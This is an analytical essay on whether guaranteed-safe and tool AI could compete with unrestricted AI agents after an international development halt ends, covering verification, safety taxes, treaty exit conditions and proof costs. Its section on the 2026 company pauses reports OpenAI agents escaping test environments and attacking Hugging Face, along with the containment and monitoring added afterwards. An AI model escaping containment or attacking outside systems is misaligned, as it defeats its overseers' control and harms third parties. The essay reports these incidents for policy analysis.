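# Competitiveness of guaranteed-safe and tool AI after a development halt ends

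## What are guaranteed-safe AI, tool AI and a development halt?

Guaranteed-safe AI and tool AI are two approaches to building advanced AI that people can rely on. Guaranteed-safe AI comes with a quantitative guarantee about what it will and will not cause. Tool AI provides answers, designs or predictions and leaves people to act on them. Some proposals to halt the development of more powerful AI rest partly on the hope that developers will use the time to build such systems. If the halt ends, these systems will have to compete with AI agents that have no such guarantee and can act on their own.

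Suppose governments lift a development halt after fifteen years. One firm sells hospitals a system that runs the drug supply, with a proof that it will never order or release anything outside set limits. A rival sells an adviser that predicts shortages and drafts orders for a pharmacist to sign. A newcomer sells a general agent that forecasts demand, negotiates with suppliers, places orders and does the hospital's billing, but has no proof of how it will behave. Hospitals, their insurers and the ministries that write the rules then choose among the three. If most of them choose the general agent, few people will use the safe designs that the halt produced.

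### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that several research groups were already pursuing. The guarantee comes from three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it fails.

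In one of their examples, a language model translates a program from C into Rust, a newer language that rules out many memory errors. The specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the old one and to contain none of a listed set of security holes. The world model covers only which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do. The verifier looks for a proof that the Rust version meets the specification under those assumptions. If it finds one, the developer can rely on the translation without understanding or trusting the language model. Otherwise, the developer does not release the code.

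Most of the world is harder to describe formally than a program's inputs. A world model for a self-driving car has to cover other road users, the weather and the car's own sensors, and one for a medical adviser has to cover the human body. The guarantee depends on how accurate that description is. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 90% if ε is one in ten thousand, and about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Where no one can put a trustworthy probability on something, especially human behaviour, the world model can include a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for all of them.

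Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by how much they establish, from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials through standardised and randomised tests to fuzzing, an automated search for inputs that make the system misbehave. At level 5 the search also covers the system's internal states. At levels 6 and 7 the search would eventually cover every possible input if it ran for ever, but that guarantee is of little use to a firm with a deadline. From level 8, the developer can calculate how much remains unexamined after a finite run. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check.

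Only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. When the paper appeared, AI companies relied mainly on evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), which belong in the lower half of the scale. The scale grades only the verifier, so a high level does not make up for a careless specification. The paper has separate scales for the other two components.

### Tool AI and agents

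The term tool AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky agreed that general AI agents would be dangerous but thought it unnecessary to build them, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* recounts. The standard example is Google Maps, which works out a route better than most people can and shows it to the driver, but does nothing more. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise, in a passage reproduced in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied within weeks that a tool with general intelligence would raise many of the same specification and safety problems.

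Agents are harder to define. A review of the policy literature, *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), found no generally accepted definition. The working definition it takes from Singapore's government framework is circular, because it describes agentic AI as systems that plan across several steps "using AI agents". *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, has a more useful definition. It defines an autonomous agent as software in which a language model keeps a memory between interactions, plans several steps towards a user's goal, uses outside tools and services to carry them out, and acts without a person's approval at each step. A chatbot that only answers questions lacks most of these features, even if it uses the same language model as an agent.

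So whether a model is a tool or an agent depends as much on how a developer sets it up as on the model itself, and the difference is a matter of degree. *ASTELD* cites a five-step scale that runs from a "tool mode", in which every action needs an instruction, to full operation without human oversight. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency, which such a scale combines. Autonomy is how far a system works without its user's involvement, while agency has more to do with what it can change in the world, for instance through the tools it can use. A program that runs calculations in the background all day has a lot of autonomy but little agency. A regulator could limit either one without limiting the other.

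An unrestricted agent is a general AI system that plans and acts towards goals on its own, with no required guarantee and no legal limit on its autonomy. Such agents are the relevant competitors to guaranteed-safe and tool AI after a halt ends.

Guaranteed-safe AI is defined by the evidence that a system is safe, and tool AI by whether a person or the system acts. A guaranteed-safe system may therefore be an agent. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to satisfy a formal book of rules in specified scenarios, with a backup system that follows a smaller core of rules outside those scenarios. The car steers without a person approving each turn. Conversely, a tool may come with no safety guarantee.

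| | Tool: a person acts on the output | Agent: the system acts |
|---|---|---|
| **With a quantitative guarantee** | A code translator whose output ships only with a proof that it matches the original | A self-driving car with verified limits on its behaviour |
| **Without one** | Google Maps, or a chatbot that answers medical questions | OpenClaw, an AI agent that can break down a complex goal and carry it out from end to end |

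A tool without a guarantee can still do harm. Its answers may be wrong, and Gwern notes that people can misuse even a tool that works safely. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, likens a tool to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, since it is neither inherently safe nor inherently unsafe. Aguirre also uses "Tool AI" more broadly than Karnofsky did. He includes narrow agents if guarantees limit what they can do, so his term covers three of the four cells and excludes only the unrestricted agent. Karnofsky's narrower sense is better for comparing competitiveness, because a buyer who has to employ someone to act on the answers has different costs from a buyer who does not.

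### The halt

A halt is an enforced international stop or cap on the development of more capable general AI. The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and research until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades. They concede that the political will does not yet exist. As of December 2026, there has been no such halt, only short voluntary pauses by single companies.

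Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes a less sweeping proposal, which he calls closing the "gates". He sees the danger in AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would allow AI with one of these properties, or with two if it is carefully managed. He proposes four measures to keep the gates closed.

- Developers would account for the computation that they use and report it to a regulator.
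- Governments would cap computation, at first at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total behind any model's output and at 10²⁰ operations per second while a model runs.
- Anyone who builds or runs a system with all three properties would face strict liability, which means answering for the harm it does whether or not they were at fault, and every firm involved would share that liability.
- Regulators would license systems in tiers, and the top tier would require quantitative guarantees of safety and control before development starts.

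The liability rule would make tools and guaranteed-safe systems cheaper to insure and sell than unrestricted agents. Developers would escape strict liability if they could show that a system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it has sufficient guarantees. Aguirre grants that AI assembled from modules that people can inspect might take more engineering than one huge network, but argues that the caps on computation would make this safer path the more practical one.

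That argument for safe designs applies while the limits hold, and how the designs would fare afterward is a separate question. Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and to become less relevant or need tightening as methods improve. The proposal leaves open that people might later choose to build a general AI they can really control, or even to hand over the running of the world, but only with deep scientific understanding and after a global discussion.

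### The safety tax and four measures of competitiveness

The safety tax, or alignment tax, is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safer system compared with the best less safe one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, while at the maximum tax, making the system safe removes all of its performance. For the cases in between, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models each developer as splitting its spending between safety, which sets the probability of a disaster, and performance, which sets its standing against rivals.

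In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested measuring the performance a model loses to alignment by the extra computation needed to recover it. If the safer model must write two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, the tax is 100%. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who rent a model over the internet can easily switch supplier. The tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, to the raw model of similar size. Human raters even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT is a more favorable case than most, because customers were paying for a model that follows instructions, whereas a proof that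 a system stays within limits does not make it any better at its job.

Young (2026) defines the tax mathematically in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*. Young assumes that a network stores safety and each of its capabilities as directions in the space of its internal activity. If the safety direction has length 1, the tax rate τ is the squared length of the part of it that lies in the space the capability directions span. At τ = 0 safety is independent of capability, and at τ = 1 every gain in safety reduces some capability. If B is the largest change that training may make to the network, the largest safety gain possible without losing capability is B√(1 − τ). At τ = 0.36, that is 80% of the gain the same change could produce if capability did not matter. One part of τ shrinks as networks grow, provided the number of capabilities does not grow in step, while another part comes from the structure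 of the data and remains. The theory covers adjustments to a network's internals but not verification overhead, the labour of writing world models and finding proofs, which guaranteed-safe systems require whatever the value of τ.

A single tax rate is too coarse for comparing competitors as different as an adviser and an agent. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguished performance, cost and date, and showed that how much each matters depends on the contest. If the first very powerful AI gives its owner a decisive lead, a project that finishes 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, the date hardly matters, and cost and performance determine which systems succeed.

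A halt shifts these weights again because it gives designs that are slow to build time to mature. A late start then matters less on the day the halt ends, and the pace at which each design improves afterwards matters more. Performance also needs to be separated from range of tasks, because a narrow system can be excellent at its own task and useless for others. That gives four measures. Price is what the buyer pays for a finished piece of work, including the wages of anyone who has to act on the system's output. Performance is how well and how fast the system does a given task. Range of tasks is how much of the buyer's work the system can do. Speed of improvement is how quickly better versions reach the market, which for a guaranteed-safe system includes the time to verify each version.

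Dalrymple and colleagues believe that guaranteed-safe AI could remain competitive with systems that lack guarantees, partly because developers must pay for thorough testing of every new system but can reuse specifications and verification methods at much lower cost. The first question is whether guaranteed-safe and tool AI could compete with unrestricted agents after a halt, which depends on whether Dalrymple and colleagues are right and whether anything similar holds for tools. If they could not compete, the second question is whether relying on them would mean restricting agents permanently, and what could make that unnecessary.

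## How could a halt end, and what would safe designs then face?

Guaranteed-safe and tool AI will have to compete with unrestricted agents only if the halt ends in a way that lets those agents onto the market, which not every ending does. The halt's fixed term may run out, or governments may loosen the limits because a condition in the agreement has been met. They may also raise the limits in stages, approving each step. A country may withdraw, or the whole regime may collapse.

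Advocates of a halt have focused on the restrictions and written little about how it would end, but Finke (2026) addresses this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

### How earlier treaties ended

Finke imagines an agreement between the NATO states and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI. Such a cap slows AI development without stopping it, because developers can still improve their data and algorithms. A few countries outside the agreement have some ability to build advanced AI. The signatories cannot switch off one another's data centres, so they comply mainly because cheating would damage their reputations.

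If the halt is a cap, loosening it only requires raising the cap. Finke calls the trigger for an increase a "relaxation condition" and expects several successive increases. A "termination condition" ends the agreement permanently.

Finke looked for precedents in nine treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, missile defence, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None of them states criteria for ending the treaty altogether, so they give designers of a halt no example of how to define in advance when its purpose has been achieved. Most of their exit clauses cover countries that want to leave before that point. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other members still do not recognise its departure. No country has left the ozone agreements.

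Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria.

- Accuracy: the condition comes true only when the risks really have fallen, even though companies with money at stake will try to satisfy it on paper and others may want the halt to continue regardless.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out. Without one, it is more likely to cheat.
- Verifiability: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the condition has come true.
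- Precedent: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

That is also Finke's order of importance. It rests on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect large economic gains from it. Greater fear makes governments more willing to give up sovereignty, and larger expected gains make accuracy matter more, because a halt that outlasts the danger wastes those gains. Finke grades seven options:

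| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
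| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. It covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI.

### When the term runs out or a condition is met

The simplest way to end a halt is to give it a fixed term, but this is harsh on safe designs because the cap lapses for every kind of system at once. Finke points out that developers who expect no renewal will use the time before the deadline to prepare. Guaranteed-safe and tool AI would then have to compete almost immediately with unrestricted agents, whose makers would have known the date for years.

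If a relaxation condition ends the halt, the result depends on what the condition requires. One of Finke's candidates is provable guarantees, based on a 2023 plan by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro in which researchers extract the algorithm a neural network has learned and prove that it meets its safety requirements. The condition might require such proofs for a class of AI systems that could deliver a significant fraction of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones. This would partly test competitiveness, since the limits would rise only once the safe systems were economically useful.

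Finke concedes that many people in AI development consider provably safe AI intractable, and offers two alternatives from current practice. The first is a model that produces no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it for a fixed time. This is hard even for today's chatbots. When Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a guarded model for about 3,000 hours, no tester broke it on all ten test questions, but several people got past every level of a separate public challenge within a week. The second alternative is a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain completely from a list of intelligible internal features. Finke does not consider any of these conditions sufficient by itself.

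Under a condition of this kind, the success of guaranteed-safe AI could bring its competitors back. A compute cap applies to all AI, so once somebody has built a provably safe system and the cap rises, every developer can use the extra computing power, with or without a proof. The condition establishes that safe systems exist and can do useful work, but it does not oblige anyone to use them. To keep those competitors out, governments would have to require proof of safety for each new system, which amounts to licensing.

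Governments might also loosen the limits before anyone has a proof, while guaranteed-safe AI is still unfinished, if they decide that further delay would do more harm than good. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, warns against demanding formal proof or near-total consensus first. During a delay, people keep dying of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure, and other threats, such as engineered pandemics, remain. By Carlsmith's rough estimate, another year of delay is justified if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects the early years of a halt to meet that threshold easily but is less sure about later decades.

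Finke's final recommendation is a five-year agreement during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke models this on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left the binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. In Finke's version, the limits apply from the start and only the exit terms come later. The plan's weakness for safe designs is that if governments cannot agree on conditions or an extension, the cap ends and unrestricted agents return without anyone having shown that they are safe.

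### An open-ended halt or approval in stages

The MIRI agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation are in place, and a cautious global project exists under international monitoring. They leave the details open. A conference would review the agreement every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend it, by consensus. Since the council's first members are the United States and China, either could keep the halt in force.

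Under this agreement, safe designs would compete with agents during the halt as well as after it, because people could keep using existing AI, including agents. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations and any research that would make general AI much more capable, but it encourages research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and industrial automation. Narrow tools could therefore improve for decades while general agents stood still. But the training limit has no exemption for systems with safety proofs, so nobody could build a large guaranteed-safe general system either. Such a halt would probably produce excellent specialised tools, verified systems for narrow jobs and theory about verifying larger systems.

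Carlsmith describes the MIRI proposal as a treaty aimed purely at halting progress. He criticises plans that focus on stopping AI and postpone the restart until the situation is stable or a broad consensus appears. He thinks governments are less likely to adopt such a plan and would struggle to sustain it for decades. Finke also reports that some people see the lack of an agreed exit as an obstacle to any agreement. The criticism is only partly fair to Scher and colleagues, who do name conditions for ending the halt, and whose draft lets a technical body revise the training limits unless the Executive Council vetoes the change. However, they give no test for deciding when the conditions have been met. They defend their approach by arguing that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so the world should prepare for a long halt, which leaders could always cut short.

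Carlsmith would prefer restrictions that continue at every level of AI development, with a realistic way to earn approval, called greenlighting, to move to the next. Within one country, this could work much like aviation safety regulation. A company would give a regulator a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and the regulator would keep the company's secrets. Companies could keep competing, and the regulator would not need to build AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them.

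This ending favors safe designs the most, because an agent cannot legally be sold unless its developer can make a safety case for it. Safe designs would still have to compete with approved agents, which could be formidable because a regulator might accept a safety case far weaker, and far easier to produce, than a mathematical guarantee.

Greenlighting is harder between rival states because it can expose trade secrets. Suppose an American company wants to take the next step and submits its safety case to an international body. The inspectors need to know how the system works to judge the case. Some of them come from China, or may secretly work for it, so the US government has to assume that the methods will leak. If China also has a hidden AI programme, the leak speeds that programme up and shortens how long the halt can hold. The same applies with the countries reversed.

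Carlsmith considers several ways around this, none of them easy. The two sides could share their methods openly, but the leader would then give up its lead. Finke puts the United States ahead by about seven months. They could do without greenlighting, but then the halt would again have no way to end. Carlsmith says only that AI-assisted evaluation or more neutral inspectors might help. One coalition could also impose the limits on everyone else and approve only its own projects, but this would concentrate a great deal of power in that coalition.

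### When a country leaves or the regime collapses

The draft agreements differ most over withdrawal. Finke would let a country leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to match the signatories' largest permitted training run and starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the signatories behind. Four months is short for an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of a set of 86. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

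Scher and colleagues would require a country leaving the halt to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, other countries may still use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes to stop it from developing superintelligence.

Under Finke's terms, a country could leave with its data centres intact and be training new agents within months. Tools and verified systems in the remaining countries might keep their customers at home, where unrestricted agents might stay illegal. Exporters and armed forces would face the competition first, and their governments would come under pressure to leave too. Under the MIRI terms, the departing country would have little to train agents with if the others enforced the rules. Scher and colleagues admit that this is uncertain, since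 sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

A collapse would be worse for safe designs than any planned ending. Scher and colleagues foresee that one could begin with leaders suspecting that a covert project will build superintelligence despite the agreement. The leaders would then weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they abandon the agreement, unrestricted agents return everywhere without notice, and whoever cheated has a head start. There may also be no functioning authority left to license anything.

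### What survives a halt

However a halt ends, agent developers will not have to start from nothing. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. A government that had deleted a dangerous model would find it very hard to prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI agreement, considers both the creation of such models and progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse.

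Chips would also survive. The MIRI draft bans research into better ones but lets factories keep making existing designs for monitored data centres, so developers might have more computing power after a long halt than when they stopped. Scher and colleagues considered closing the factories and destroying the chips. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they decided the extra safety was not clearly worth the cost.

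Skilled people are the asset most likely to be lost during a halt. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Under the draft, governments would interview these people and track their jobs. It cites the centre that kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful employment after 1994. Over fifteen or twenty years, many of the researchers would retire, and a new generation would have trained on narrow applications. But the earlier researchers' published methods would remain, along with working agents that newcomers could study.

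Agent companies therefore start with an advantage. When the limits lift, they can switch on products that customers already know how to use, and improve them with methods that worked before. To compete, a developer of guaranteed-safe AI needs to have finished most of its research during the halt.

### How fast a smaller developer could catch up

Illicit developers may catch up before a halt formally ends. Algorithmic progress lowers the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, so a developer with few chips can eventually match one that has many but is making no progress. Carlsmith calculates how long this would take from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed halves about every eight months. At that rate, an actor with a share *s* of the leader's computing power catches up after 8 × log₂(1/*s*) months. This is about 27 months (3.3 halvings)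 for an actor with 10% of the leader's computing power, and about 53 months (6.6 halvings) for one with 1%.

These figures are less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, which puts the wait anywhere from 17 to 47 months for the actor with 10% and from 33 to 93 months for the one with 1%. Newer estimates widen the range further. Barnett collects figures from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction in the computing power needed each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, arrive at 2.1-fold for the years 2012 to 2023. The same calculation with each of these rates gives very different amounts of time:

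| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computing power needed | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's computing power | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, as used by Carlsmith | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 53 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 37 months | 74 months |
| Lowest figure in Barnett | 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| Highest figure in Barnett | 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

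All of these rates come from a period without a halt, when computing budgets were growing several-fold a year. A cap would probably slow progress, partly because the largest gains in efficiency have grown with scale. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small language models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than half. The transformer, however, was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older type of network, at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. When the results are extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of the progress the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

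If that pattern holds, a cap on computing power slows progress in two ways. Developers below the cap cannot get the full benefit of a new method, and they may not notice a method whose advantage appears only at large scale. An illicit developer with 1% of the leader's computing power would also progress more slowly than the frontier average in the table. However, the experiments used small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and did not cover reasoning models or recent advances in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

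Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is less optimistic about caps. He listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computing power used to develop each. Half would have been possible even if each developer had been limited to eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The two findings are compatible, because half of the innovations need not account for half of the gains. Still, Barnett's count suggests that a small group could keep inventing methods during a halt and apply them at scale once it ended.

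This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as computing power. Barnett's later paper argues that any halt of more than a few months would probably need to restrict research in some way. Research is much harder to police than a data centre, and harder still if AI systems can do it themselves. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous AI for a few years and possibly longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades. Legal developers, including those working on general guaranteed-safe systems, would also obey a research ban while a secret project carried on.

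### The company pauses of 2026

The only real restarts to date followed voluntary pauses at a single company. Those pauses lasted about two weeks or less, far too little time to build a different kind of AI, so they are weak evidence about a halt of many years. They do provide a little evidence about what a developer changes before it resumes.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI had found that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack capability in the company's safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era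 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), engineers restarted work by reviewing the suspended jobs one by one, moving safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, and keeping the largest planned training run on hold until they had more evidence. This was a small-scale form of greenlighting in which the company approved its own work.

The new safeguards failed in September, when OpenAI's agents again escaped from a secure environment, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. During that pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI acknowledged in the paper that it could not yet match the rigour of safety cases in aviation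 or nuclear power.

Training resumed with tighter containment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now has no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI continued to train general AI agents under these restrictions rather than switching to tool AI or systems with safety proofs.

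Competition also continued during the pauses. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were strong enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. A developer that can keep its agents and guard them for roughly that much extra computing has little commercial reason to replace them with a verified system that costs more.

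## What does a safety guarantee cost?

OpenAI's extra monitoring does not prove anything about what an agent will do next, so a developer who wants a quantitative guarantee needs more than monitoring. The verification overhead has four parts.

- One-off work: writing the world model and the safety specification, and finding the first proof.
- Running cost: checking the system's actions or answers while it is in use.
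- Renewal: verifying again whenever the developer releases a new version or the world model goes out of date.
- Lost scope: safe and useful actions that the system has to refuse because the verifier cannot prove them safe.

For the hospital drug supply, the one-off work is to model the drugs, suppliers and wards and to set the limits that no order may break. After that, the system checks each order, the developer proves each new version safe, and a pharmacist handles the sensible orders that the system could not clear.

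A halt mainly helps with the one-off work. Governments or firms can pay for it over fifteen years while no rival gains ground, and the developer may never have to recover the money from customers. Running costs, renewal and lost scope continue for as long as the product is on sale. Once the halt ends, the developer bears these burdens while competing with agents that are free of them.

### Proofs about software

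For years the usual example of how much work verification takes was seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the rest of a computer. Its developers proved that the kernel's code meets a formal specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), they needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. At 250 working days a year, that is fewer than two lines of verified code per person per day. The proofs for CompCert, a verified compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that automates much of this work, but its users often still have to write hints for the verifier, which most programmers have never learned to do.

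Language models are well suited to writing proofs. A proof checker is a small program that rejects any proof with an invalid step, so a model that writes nonsense wastes only some computing time. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change the economics of verification completely.

Much of that change came within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

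The properties are narrow. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library generated inputs and check for crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that the compiled test program will exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. It assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. The guarantee doesn't cover library functions that no test calls, or wrong answers that the tests don't check. Claude had to repair some of the code before it could prove anything about it, and it could not prove some other targets at all.

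The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET. The ratio of proof to code is worse than seL4's, but that hardly matters, because no person has to write or read the proofs. Comparing a few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates the saving, since it is much easier to prove that a program never crashes than to prove that it does everything its specification requires.

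A Google DeepMind project comes closer to the seL4 standard. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. AI agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor executes each instruction. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

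Verified code doesn't have to run more slowly, either. Programmers used to rewrite software in a language that suited the verifier, which could make it slower. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved their theorems about Signal's unmodified code, so the verification doesn't slow it down.

For software, then, the cost of finding a proof has fallen so far that a developer could afford it without a halt. This gives guaranteed-safe AI only a limited competitive advantage, because the proofs came from general AI models made by two of the leading AI companies. After a halt, an unrestricted agent could also write verified software for its customers, even if nobody had proved anything about the agent's own behaviour.

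### Why world models stay expensive

An AI can find a proof by trying millions of steps because a proof checker immediately rejects the invalid ones. No program can reject a false world model this way, so people find the errors by comparing the model with the world, which takes experiments, measurements and sometimes accidents.

Software avoids most of this difficulty. A program runs on a processor, which engineers designed to follow a published manual. Once somebody has put the manual into mathematical form, the same description works for every program that runs on the chip. The specification for the 123 libraries also took little work, because programmers had already written the fuzz tests and everybody agrees that a program should not crash. No such manual describes how a hospital's patients behave, and the staff may disagree about how much risk of a shortage is acceptable.

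Even in software, a proof leaves the specification unchecked. OpenNET describes another part of Anthropic's project, in which Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the programming language Python and proved that it matched a formal account of the language. The proof did not show whether the formal account matched Python as people use it, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known oddities. That is an excellent result, but it comes from testing rather than proof. The test also relied on a standard implementation of Python that anyone can run a million times, and a hospital cannot check a specification this way because it cannot rerun a flu epidemic.

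*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for Runtime Verification, a firm that checks software for clients, also reports that cheaper proofs have moved the bottleneck to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

People disagree about how far this limits guaranteed-safe AI. Engineers who doubt the whole approach argue that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about an AI acting in the real world. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that some of the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

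Advocates of provable safety accept many of these points. They reply that formal methods may have spread slowly in the past, but AI systems will soon be much better at mathematics, and people will need stronger protection because attackers will have those systems too. The software proofs of 2026 support the prediction about mathematics. The objection about biology and starting conditions still stands, because better mathematics is not enough to determine what an unfamiliar strand of RNA does.

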